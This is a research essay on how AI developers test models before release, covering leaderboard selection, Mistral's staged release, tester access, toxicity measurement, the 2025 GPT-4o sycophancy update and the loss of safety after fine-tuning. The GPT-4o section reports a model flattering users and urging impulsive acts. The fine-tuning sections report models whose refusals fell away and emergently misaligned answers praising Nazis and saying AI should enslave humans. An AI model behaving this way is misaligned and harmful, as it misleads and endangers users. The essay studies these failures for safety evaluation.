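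Picking the best of many results makes a model look better than it is. Singh and colleagues studied this effect on scores, but it also affects safety tests. A model with a failure rate of 0.6% has a 5% chance of completing 500 independent chats without a failure. If a developer ran the same test on 27 variants with that failure rate, the chance that at least one would show no failures is $1 - 0.95^{27}$, or 75%. The developer could publish that variant and truthfully report that it had no failures, but readers would need to know about the other 26 to interpret the result.

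Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score and set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per developer. They don't oppose private testing itself, because it lets people try models in development. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They acknowledge that the study grew out of Cohere's experience entering its own models, one of which seemed to appear in too few contests.

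Their figures suggest that this pattern was widespread. The 83 open-weight models together received an estimated 29.7% of the site's data, while OpenAI alone received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Closed models appeared in contests more often, so users had fewer chances to find faults in the open-weight models, which could not be withdrawn after release.

Developers can also train on what voters type. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Such training makes a good Arena result weaker evidence of how the model will respond to people who write differently.

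### Open-weight releases in 2026

The French company Mistral combined public and private testing before releasing the weights of its trillion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4. In *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, dated 6 October 2026, it opened a public preview through an API and promised the weights by the end of the month. Until then, cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team the same model, searching for failures, with less moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. The weights came out on 29 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported that day in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

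The less moderated version is a strength of this design because it was closer to what people can run once they have the weights. Users of the public preview could show how the standard version behaves in everyday use.

Mistral's brief description of the red-teaming identifies the testers by type but doesn't give the number of people or chats, so readers can't apply the rule of three. Mistral also sets a deadline for publishing the weights without naming any finding that would postpone it. The company had commercial reasons to keep to its schedule. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that it was pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

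The model also changed during the test. In *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, Mistral attributes the improvement to feedback from the preview and three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. A report from the first week therefore described a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral published. The red-teamers may have received later versions too, but even if they found no problems in the preview, the final weights could still have some.

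Mistral reports that the final model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests drawn from three public test sets, compared with about 95% for the preview. It calls this the highest rate it measured among open models, and its chart shows DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 51%. The improvement over the preview could be due to chance, since if there were 200 prompts, it would amount to three or four more refusals. A more basic limitation is that anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Mistral's figure describes the model as released, whereas before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to see how dangerous an attacker could make it.

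Mistral quotes an outside test by Booz Allen, an American consultancy, in which the model matched other leading models at finding vulnerabilities in source code, at an attractive cost. Mistral also says that its work with security vendors after the preview tested the model's strengths in reproducing and patching vulnerabilities. These tests are useful, but a tester who spends three weeks on them may report no toxicity simply because they never looked for any.

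Mistral's training data included more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. Cybersecurity specialists have no particular reason to check for abusive replies in Maltese, for example. Users of the public preview were more likely to come across them, and Mistral invited those users to share feedback on social media. Someone who gets a mildly demeaning reply may not bother to post it, though people do post screenshots of shocking ones.

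Amazon (2026) published the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and office work, on 1 December. Its announcement leads with performance, including scores on public coding tests and on tasks from Amazon's own businesses that it kept out of training. Amazon also compares the model's speed and cost with those of its rivals. Launch posts are mainly for customers, and developers often report safety work elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, summarised GPT-2's biases in a model card, a document that accompanies a model's weights. The announcement's focus on performance is therefore poor evidence about whether outsiders tested Ergo before its release.

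Competitors' comparisons don't show whether Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, gave anyone outside the company early access either. They only report how the models perform. Mistral's chart shows the Chinese model Kimi K3 refusing 94% of malicious cyber requests, almost as many as Mistral's own model. Amazon's tables include a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beats Ergo on several coding tests.

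Of these releases, Mistral Large 4 has the clearest public record of outside testing before publication. Testing can happen without a public record, because state authorities may not want to reveal their methods and partner companies may have signed confidentiality agreements.

### How the terms of access shape the findings

A developer can give capable testers early access and still limit what the public learns from them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* summarises OpenAI's terms for sharing GPT-2. Partners had to send an update every four weeks, submit anything they wanted to publish 30 days in advance, and get OpenAI's approval to publish it. The terms also set no limit on partners' liability.

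The regular updates meant OpenAI could learn of a problem long before a paper appeared. The right of approval weakened the public evidence, because readers could not tell whether a partner that published nothing had found nothing or had not received permission. OpenAI did publicise Middlebury's unflattering finding, so it was willing to release some bad news. The unlimited liability may have put off small research groups that could not afford a legal dispute.

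When a developer controls publication, outsiders have to allow for both failures that testers didn't report and reports that the developer didn't publish. Suppose testers report half the failures they meet, and the developer publishes half of those reports. If the public record shows no failures in 500 independent chats, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.4%, compared with 0.6% if every failure were published. If the developer suppresses every embarrassing report, a clean record gives no upper bound.

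Developers also influence which questions testers ask. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 for access to its next frontier models. It suggested that they develop new evaluations or demonstrate dangerous capabilities. For the demonstrations, it encouraged scenarios that were impossible with widely used models and tools. This is a reasonable way to look for severe new risks, but a researcher who wanted to count racist insults would not have fitted that part of the programme well, because existing models already produce them. OpenAI said that early access did not replace its formal safety testing or red-teaming.

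Some kinds of harm also take longer to study than most programmes allow. Solaiman notes that staged releases have no standard length, and that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks and sometimes months or years. GPT-2's nine-month schedule allowed time for surveys and fine-tuning experiments, whereas Mistral published its weights 23 days after opening the preview.

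Outside evaluators of closed models may have even less time. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a few days, evaluators can run existing tests, but they will struggle to design, debug and rerun a new one. They may miss a dangerous ability, or overstate one because they have no time to recheck a surprising result.

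Fear of losing access can affect testers even if the developer has never punished anyone. Early access is often a favour, and a tester who embarrasses the developer over one model may worry about not getting the next. The pressure is probably strongest on organisations whose work depends on seeing models early, and these organisations are also likely to have the most testing experience. A developer could reduce this pressure by promising testers access to future models, whatever they publish about the current one.

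### A neutral board and deeper access

In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board". Such a board would be a more thorough remedy, because testers would no longer depend on the developer for their next invitation. Independent audits would take place during a staged release, and federal auditors could take the board's place. The paper acknowledges that even this may not reveal every use.

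By choosing a more varied group, a board could also make a clean result rule out more without adding testers.

A board might choose testers well, but they could still produce weak evidence if the developer could veto their publications or impose a one-week deadline. Developers could also fairly object that a board would decide who received a model but would not bear the consequences if a recipient leaked it. The US government's role in approving early customers for GPT-5.6 moved some of the selection outside the company, but on security grounds, which tend to favour a few familiar organisations over a varied group.

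In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues addressed what evaluators can do once a developer has admitted them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they match to the code's different standards:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Standard in the EU code |
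|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| 2 | Some view of the internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities | State of the art |
| 3 | Full view of the internals, and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results | More innovative |

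The proposal concerns dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but deeper access would also help with toxicity. Testers who can see word probabilities can estimate the chance of an abusive reply without waiting for the model to produce one, and those who can fine-tune the model can check whether a little further training makes it abusive. By these criteria, an open-weight release seems to need the third level whenever the developer is undecided, because an irreversible decision then depends on the evaluators' findings.

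Evaluators who know what the developer has already tested can concentrate on what it missed, and a description of the training data may help them predict where the model will fail. Public documents don't always include this information. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, from December 2025, recorded that Mistral provided no information about how it acquired its training data. The report predates Mistral Large 4, and a company can tell its testers more than it tells the public.

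Developers have several reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learn how to get around those filters, and might leak that knowledge or use it. A malicious evaluator could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and other design details, and an evaluator who works with several companies may accidentally pass one company's secrets to another. Staff also have to set up secure access and supervise the evaluation, and a long evaluation can delay a launch.

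Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries. Developers could let evaluators examine the model's internals through an API, without handing over the weights, and issue temporary accounts that expire automatically. They could keep sensitive documents in a reading room on their own premises. Standard terms and a single contact person would save staff time.

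Some of the technical methods are still awkward. Secure enclaves (protected computing environments), for example, need all the parties online at the same time. Confidentiality agreements are another suggested safeguard, but they create the problem that GPT-2's partners faced unless the agreements let testers publish what they find about harm.

Several objections are weaker when a developer plans to publish the weights. Everyone will soon be able to see the model's design and word probabilities, so hiding them from evaluators protects little. Attackers will also be able to use their own machines to look for ways around the model's refusals. The developer still has to pay for staff time, prevent a leak before it has made its decision, and protect anything it won't publish, such as training data.

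## What testers can learn about toxicity by chatting with a model

A tester who can only chat with a hosted model can still report replies that seem toxic, meaning abusive, hateful or demeaning, and needs no special training to recognise an insult. These reports are not a full test for toxicity, though, because each tester sees only the replies to their own prompts, and other people may judge the same replies differently.

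### How researchers measure toxicity

To calculate a toxicity rate, researchers need a set of prompts and a judge, which can be a person or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built a widely used set of prompts, *RealToxicityPrompts*, from 100,000 sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They cut each sentence in half, gave a model the first half, and had it write an ending.

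A classifier called Perspective API then estimated the probability that each ending was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues counted an ending as toxic if this probability was at least 0.5.

RealToxicityPrompts sampled 25 endings for each prompt and reported how often at least one was toxic. For GPT-2, this happened with 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. The second figure is high partly because the model had 25 tries. If every non-toxic prompt were equally risky, a 2.6% chance per try would produce it, since $1 - 0.974^{25} \approx 0.48$. Readers comparing published toxicity rates therefore have to check how many tries each model had.

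Classifiers also make mistakes. Gehman and colleagues' own judgments agreed with Perspective's on 88% of 100 human-written documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. They cite research showing that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in African American English and in harmless sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". A model that talks politely about gay people could get a worse score than one that avoids the subject.

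Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will close after 31 December 2026. Researchers will then need a different toxicity classifier, so they won't be able to score later models in exactly the same way.

Human raters can consider context and tone, but they cost more, and their answers depend on what they are asked. Some studies ask whether a reply is toxic, others how toxic it is on a five-point scale, and others whether it is "unsafe", which can include false medical advice as well as abuse.

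### An informal report and a measured rate

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) measured a toxicity rate of 4.1% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A tester who tries 20 prompts on the same model could still see no toxic output and accurately report that it seemed fine.

The 4.1% is an average over 2,400 prompts. About 1,000 were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, and the model's output was toxic for 1.0% of them. Another 1,000 came from the same collection but had high scores for severe toxicity, and the rate for these was 7.2%. The remaining 400 concerned race, gender, age and religion. If our tester tried 20 prompts like the random sample, the chance of seeing no toxic output would be 82%, compared with 22% for 20 prompts like the severe ones.

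The average depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model. Even the 1.0% probably overstates what ordinary users would see, because Gehman and colleagues deliberately collected a much higher share of toxic sentences than a random sample of the web would contain.

The classifier that Hawkins and colleagues used also had a narrower definition of toxicity than a tester would. It counts only abuse aimed at a group characteristic such as religion or gender. If the model called our tester an idiot, the tester would surely report it, but the classifier wouldn't count it. The researchers looked at only one short output per prompt, whereas a tester can ask a follow-up question and see whether the model becomes hostile.

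A developer learns from a tester's report whether one person came across anything objectionable in one session. The measured rate is how often the model's output crosses a classifier's threshold on a fixed set of prompts, so it is much better for comparing models. On the same prompts, Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT had a rate of 0.6%, which a few testers could not reliably distinguish from 4.1% from their impressions alone. The tester's report is more useful for problems that the classifier wasn't built to detect. Neither shows what share of users will receive abuse after release.

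### How much raters disagree

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected an unusually large number of opinions on each conversation. They recruited 123 American raters to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and kept 104 after excluding those who did careless work. Of these, 57 were women and 47 were men; 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. A conversation counted as unsafe if a rater saw any of several problems in it, including harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and political statements. By this broad definition, 33% of the ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

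A company expert also labelled each conversation, and this label differed from the raters' majority view in 34% of cases. In nearly all of these, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. The majority may not have missed real harm every time, since the experts wrote the rating guidelines and may have applied them more strictly than ordinary users would want. But a developer that relies on volunteers to find breaches of its policy should expect them to overlook many.

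In a chat test, usually only one person sees each reply. If a third of people would object to a reply, a randomly chosen tester has a two-in-three chance of not objecting. With three randomly chosen people, the chance that none would object falls to 30%. A developer hosting the model can reduce this problem by showing a sample of logged replies to several other raters.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how these judgements vary with people's backgrounds. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated the replies that a model without safety training gave to gender-related prompts. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Age, ethnicity and political views made no significant difference to the toxicity ratings, though conservatives and Black participants rated the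 replies as more emotionally aware than liberals and white participants did, respectively.

Across all the qualities they rated, people who saw the same reply gave different scores in 85.3% of cases. This overstates the disagreement, because it includes cases where people chose neighbouring points on a five-point scale. Women disagreed with one another about toxicity roughly as much as men did. Both groups scored 0.38 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

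People outside a group can overestimate harm to it as well as miss it. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues asked 828 Americans whether 6,822 short posts, some shown as part of a conversation, would be toxic to the group they mentioned. The eight groups included Muslims, Black people and women. The researchers defined toxic language as abuse, stereotyping and hate speech. Members of the group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw. The posts were not chatbot replies, so the rates may differ when testers chat with a model.

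A developer may find it harder to notice differences between countries if all its testers live near its office. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight collections of ratings. They used the World Values Survey to sort countries into four groups by how traditional or secular their values are and how much they emphasise survival or self-expression. They then looked for items that a majority in exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. In one collection, a comment expressing disgust at the Roman Catholic Church offended none of eight raters from one group and all five from another.

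About 10% of items met this test in most of the collections. In a second part of DICES, which had 990 conversations and raters from India and the United States, the share was 13.1%, or 130 conversations. Of these, 107 were probably unsafe only to the Indian raters and 23 only to the American raters. A developer with only American testers could have missed the 107, about 11% of the whole set, however many Americans it recruited. The overall share fell to about 3% when Saakyan and colleagues raised the threshold for evidence.

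The testers' ages also matter, because ten engineers in their late twenties would be a poor guide to what a 60-year-old finds offensive. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. That study measured general preference, but *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that ratings of offensiveness and politeness also differed more by age than by gender or education.

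A developer needs several testers from each important group, because one woman or one Indian tester can't represent the rest. In the collections that Saakyan and colleagues studied, age, gender and (where recorded) ethnicity explained only about 5% of the variation between raters on average, and cultural background explained about as much. Most of the variation was between individuals with similar backgrounds.

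Having AI models do the rating might avoid this expense, but agreement among models isn't necessarily accuracy, and it can hide real disagreement among users. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models agreed with one another more than people did when rating the harmfulness of stereotypes, with a typical spread of 0.61 points for models and 1.00 for people. The agreement is also incomplete, since *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of AI raters gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples.

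Saakyan and colleagues tested only small models and found that these could not reliably predict the judgements of the four cultural groups. Stronger models might do better. The fine-tuned models were more useful for picking out replies that people from different cultures would probably disagree about, which a developer could show to a mixed panel.

### What free conversation finds well

Frequent failures will show up in almost any kind of conversation. When Gehman and colleagues had five models from 2020 or earlier write without a prompt, a classifier typically scored the most toxic of 100 short outputs above 0.5 for toxicity. Anyone reading those outputs would probably have noticed a problem without the classifier.

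Needless refusals should also be easy to spot, because testers know what they asked for and whether it was harmless. Petrova and colleagues' results suggest that people readily notice when one model is more useful than another, though the study didn't count refusals. Participants talked to two models at once about any topic they liked, and declared an overall tie in only 10% of comparisons. If a tester asks a cooking question and gets a lecture about knife safety, they will probably complain without special instructions.

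People can also notice harms that nobody has written a test for, especially when they have experienced similar treatment. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans affected by prejudice against people who study at universities outside Seoul. A standard test written in English is unlikely to cover this prejudice, and even people in South Korea may see it as a fair judgement of merit.

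In 45-minute sessions, the participants made 82 attempts to get biased output from commercial chatbots and judged 52 of them successful. Many based their prompts on discrimination they had experienced or feared. Kim and colleagues gave them a goal, some training and optional templates, so the conversations were not entirely free. The study shows that people without technical expertise can find a local form of bias in under an hour if they know what it looks like. The researchers didn't give the same task to graduates of prestigious universities, so we can't tell from the study how much outsiders would have missed.

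### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testers may notice an odd tone before they can explain what is wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with a GPT-4o update that the company soon withdrew. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

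The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI ran the model through fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also chatted informally with the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, but some were worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its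 researchers were already studying related problems.

OpenAI then had to weigh good measurements against a few people's unease. It released the update because trial users had responded well, and later said this had been the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

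About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had published the updated weights, it could not have withdrawn them.

Adding more users to the A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. People often enjoy flattery, so the new version's flattery was partly why they approved of it. With ten times as many users, OpenAI might only have become more confident that people liked the new version.

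*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it replied with lines celebrating hunger. The reply would have been dangerous for someone who really had the disorder, but a toxicity classifier would probably have missed it because it was neither rude nor hateful.

The episode is good evidence that informal judgement can detect something that measurements miss, but weaker evidence about how often this happens. OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier models also felt slightly off to someone and turned out to be harmless. If testers say this before every release, the company can learn very little from the warning. The people who noticed were also experienced model designers who knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave. An outside tester using a model for the first time may have nothing to compare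 it with.

A developer can use even a vague warning to decide what to measure next. In this case, OpenAI could have written a few hundred prompts in which users describe bad plans, and compared how often the old and new versions encouraged those plans.

OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned to let some users volunteer for an earlier "alpha" phase of testing. The promise to block releases addresses the main failure in April, when the company released the model despite a warning. More volunteers would have helped only if OpenAI had been willing to act on their feedback.

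### What free conversation tends to miss

Ordinary conversations rarely test a model's safety. In the study by Petrova and colleagues at Prolific, a participant-recruitment company, people declared a tie on "trust, ethics and safety" in 65% of comparisons. Most had asked for information, often about health, sport or technology. The models may have been equally safe, but the researchers also suggest that these conversations seldom gave people anything to judge, and they recommend scenarios designed to test safety.

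Testers who chat with a model can easily miss failures that are rare but still common enough to matter. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on an early large language model, warned that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably cause serious problems for applications. A tester who holds 50 chats has a 61% chance of missing a failure that occurs in one chat out of 100.

Testers also can't judge replies in languages they don't speak. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with 22 people who test language models, gives the example of a user worried about using their phone. The model's answer in Chinese, unlike its answer in another language, dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. One interviewee said that a model can be very safe when a prompt is in a single language and still fail when the prompt mixes several. Many bilingual people write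 this way every day, but testers who share only English would have no reason to try it.

A developer can't easily use a classifier in place of testers who speak a dialect. Classifiers overestimate toxicity in African American English, so they can flag harmless replies in that dialect as toxic. A developer would need speakers of the dialect both to hold the conversations and to check the scores.

Testers can also miss problems that emerge in long conversations, and much of the research on raters has the same limitation. The conversations in DICES had at most five turns. Those in Petrova and colleagues' study had a median of six, and the researchers acknowledge that such short exchanges can't show whether a model gets worse over a long one. One practitioner in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* said that a model that is hard to make fail in the first turn may fail much more easily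 later. In its first statement about GPT-4o, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A tester who opens a new chat for every question would miss a model that becomes more flattering or hostile over several weeks.

Users in distress may be the hardest group for an informal test to cover. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had become much more common within a year. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a more deliberate approach at Microsoft, where testers pose as people who have lost a loved one, want mental health advice or intend to harm themselves. They are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests. The paper argues that only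 people can judge some results, such as whether a reply makes them uncomfortable.

Role-play has limits because a calm tester may not write as a desperate person would, or be hurt by the same reply. But asking vulnerable people to do the testing can harm them. In Kim and colleagues' study, distress rose sharply during the session, and five of the 20 participants had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend further support. One described a pounding heartbeat, and others said they felt hurt or ashamed. The researchers had already turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, a sensible precaution that also excluded the people a biased reply might hurt most.

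## What fine-tuning before release shows

Testers who can fine-tune a model before its release can study some of the versions that other people will make from the weights. They can fine-tune it on ordinary data, such as school maths or customer-service conversations, to sample what well-meaning users will produce. They can also fine-tune it adversarially to estimate the worst that a capable attacker could obtain.

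### Toxicity after ordinary fine-tuning

Hawkins and colleagues, whose 2024 study measured the 4.1% toxicity rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also tested how further training changes such rates. They took six small models that Google, Meta and Microsoft had already tuned to follow instructions, and trained each one on Dolly, a public collection of 15,000 requests and answers for tasks such as summarising text. Dolly contains no intentionally toxic material. The researchers used LoRA, a method that needs little computing power because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training needed only one pass through the data on a single modest processor.

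They gave every version the same 2,400 prompts and used the same classifier. They also tested the base models, the versions from before the developers trained them to follow instructions. Microsoft had not published its base models.

| Model | Base model | Developer's tuned version | After training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
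| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' own tuning reduced toxicity in all four models with a published base version. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found the same for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, although the tuned versions still produced some toxic text. Training on the Dolly dataset then undid most of the reduction in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Only Llama-2-7B showed no clear change.

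Chatting with the original models would have been a poor way to predict these results. Google's two models were the least toxic before fine-tuning, but one of them, Gemma-2B, was the most toxic after it. The increase is easy to detect once someone has fine-tuned a variant. A tester who drew 50 of the 2,400 prompts at random would have a 74% chance of seeing nothing toxic from the original Gemma-2-2B, but only a 5% chance with the Dolly version.

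Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The models may forget the developer's safety training, in which case their toxicity should move back towards the base model's rate. Or they may pick up patterns from the new data, in which case different models trained on Dolly should end up with similar rates. The six rates were much closer together after training on Dolly, but the base models' rates were also fairly close, so this doesn't show which explanation is right. Forgetting alone would not explain why Gemma-2B ended up well above its base rate.

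The researchers also tested 12 popular variants that others had published on Hugging Face. Three had more than double the toxicity rate of their original models, including a variant of Phi-3-mini with a rate of 10.0%, up from 3.5%. Four had slightly lower rates than the originals. A variant's purpose did not reliably predict its toxicity. The rate was 10.0% for an "uncensored" Llama-2 but only 0.8% for a Gemma-2-2B variant altered to stop refusing requests. On the most provocative prompts, a version of Llama-3.1 tuned for German was less toxic than the original, and one tuned for Chinese was more toxic.

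None of the 12 variants came with published safety results. Twelve is also too few to predict whether the next variant will be harmful. Even if all 12 were harmless, the upper bound on the share of harmful variants would be 22%.

### Refusals that disappear by accident

Later studies have mostly measured whether a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small models from Meta and Mistral on versions of Dolly and a similar collection, Alpaca, that contained no safety-related questions. When given 440 unsafe requests, both models complied substantially more often after training on either collection than before.

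The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed, an arbitrary number that controls the randomness in training. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed could change the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled from 73% to 82%. A tester who trains only one version may therefore get an unusually high or low result, and should repeat the run with other seeds before drawing conclusions from a small difference.

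Fraser and colleagues also trained the Meta model on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less damage than training on answers written by people, which suggests that the new content matters more than the training process itself. Tests that use data from the testers' own work should therefore be more informative than tests that reuse text the model wrote.

Compliance and toxicity can change separately. Training on Dolly made the Mistral model's replies to the hate-speech requests it fulfilled more toxic on average, and some became extremely toxic. The Meta model fulfilled more requests after training, but the average toxicity of its replies changed little. In one case, it technically did as asked but wrote something essentially harmless.

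Larger models have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that training on Dolly made models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters substantially more harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that even training on school maths problems weakened two models' safety, though less than training on deliberately harmful examples did. In *NeST* (2026), attacks on ten adapted models succeeded 53.8% of the time on average, up from 44.5% for the original models. *SafeGene* (2026) tested five model families on four tasks and found that fine-tuning "often" made attacks more successful, though not always.

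*SafeTune* (2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about making illegal drugs. Its score on a medical exam barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a hospital that tested only its medical knowledge would have missed the problem.

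The danger is more obvious when the training data contains abuse. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) tested models that were supposed to answer toxic messages constructively. The untuned model's replies to 128 such messages scored at most 0.43 for toxicity on Perspective's scale, below the usual cut-off of 0.5. Every version fine-tuned on Reddit conversations exceeded that cut-off at least once.

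Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited published models. In one family, based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, eight models scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original. One of the eight is the base model from before instruction tuning, and without it the drop is about 3.1 points. One of the other seven scored 6.2 points higher than the original. In a second family, based on a Qwen model, average safety did not fall, but the variants refused more harmless requests. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages don't represent Hugging Face models as a whole.

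A developer can't test every training set the public might use, but it can ask testers from different fields to supply their own data. It can then check each fine-tuned version of the model for refusals and toxicity, as well as for the skill it was meant to learn.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also change seemingly unrelated behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

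The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight harmless questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways the training data never showed. These answers included praise for Nazi ideology, violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

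Training on secure code did not cause the effect. The effect also did not appear on the same questions after training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers, since slipping flaws into someone's program without telling them looks malicious in a way that supplying a requested example does not.

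A tester who checked only the coding task would see that the model had learned what its training data taught. A test of refusals might also miss the wider change, because the insecure-code models typically still declined openly harmful requests. To find it, the tester has to ask ordinary questions about other subjects. If 20% of answers were bad, 14 answers would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions, so a tester could still miss it by choosing questions that rarely draw bad answers.

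Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance was enough to cause it. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the training data. Toxicity can rise too. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models trained on up to 1,000 wrong answers to trivia questions, with the highest average toxicity score, 0.24, after 800 examples.

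Newer and more capable models can also be affected. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code made both GPT models and two large Qwen models, including Qwen3.5, less aligned. A developer that saves money by fine-tuning only the smallest model in a family could therefore miss a problem in the largest.

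These experiments show that a tester can't infer a model's general behaviour from the subject of its training data. They don't measure how often ordinary users will cause emergent misalignment. Most of them used training data written at least partly by AI models, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict practical harm.

### Harm that depends on context

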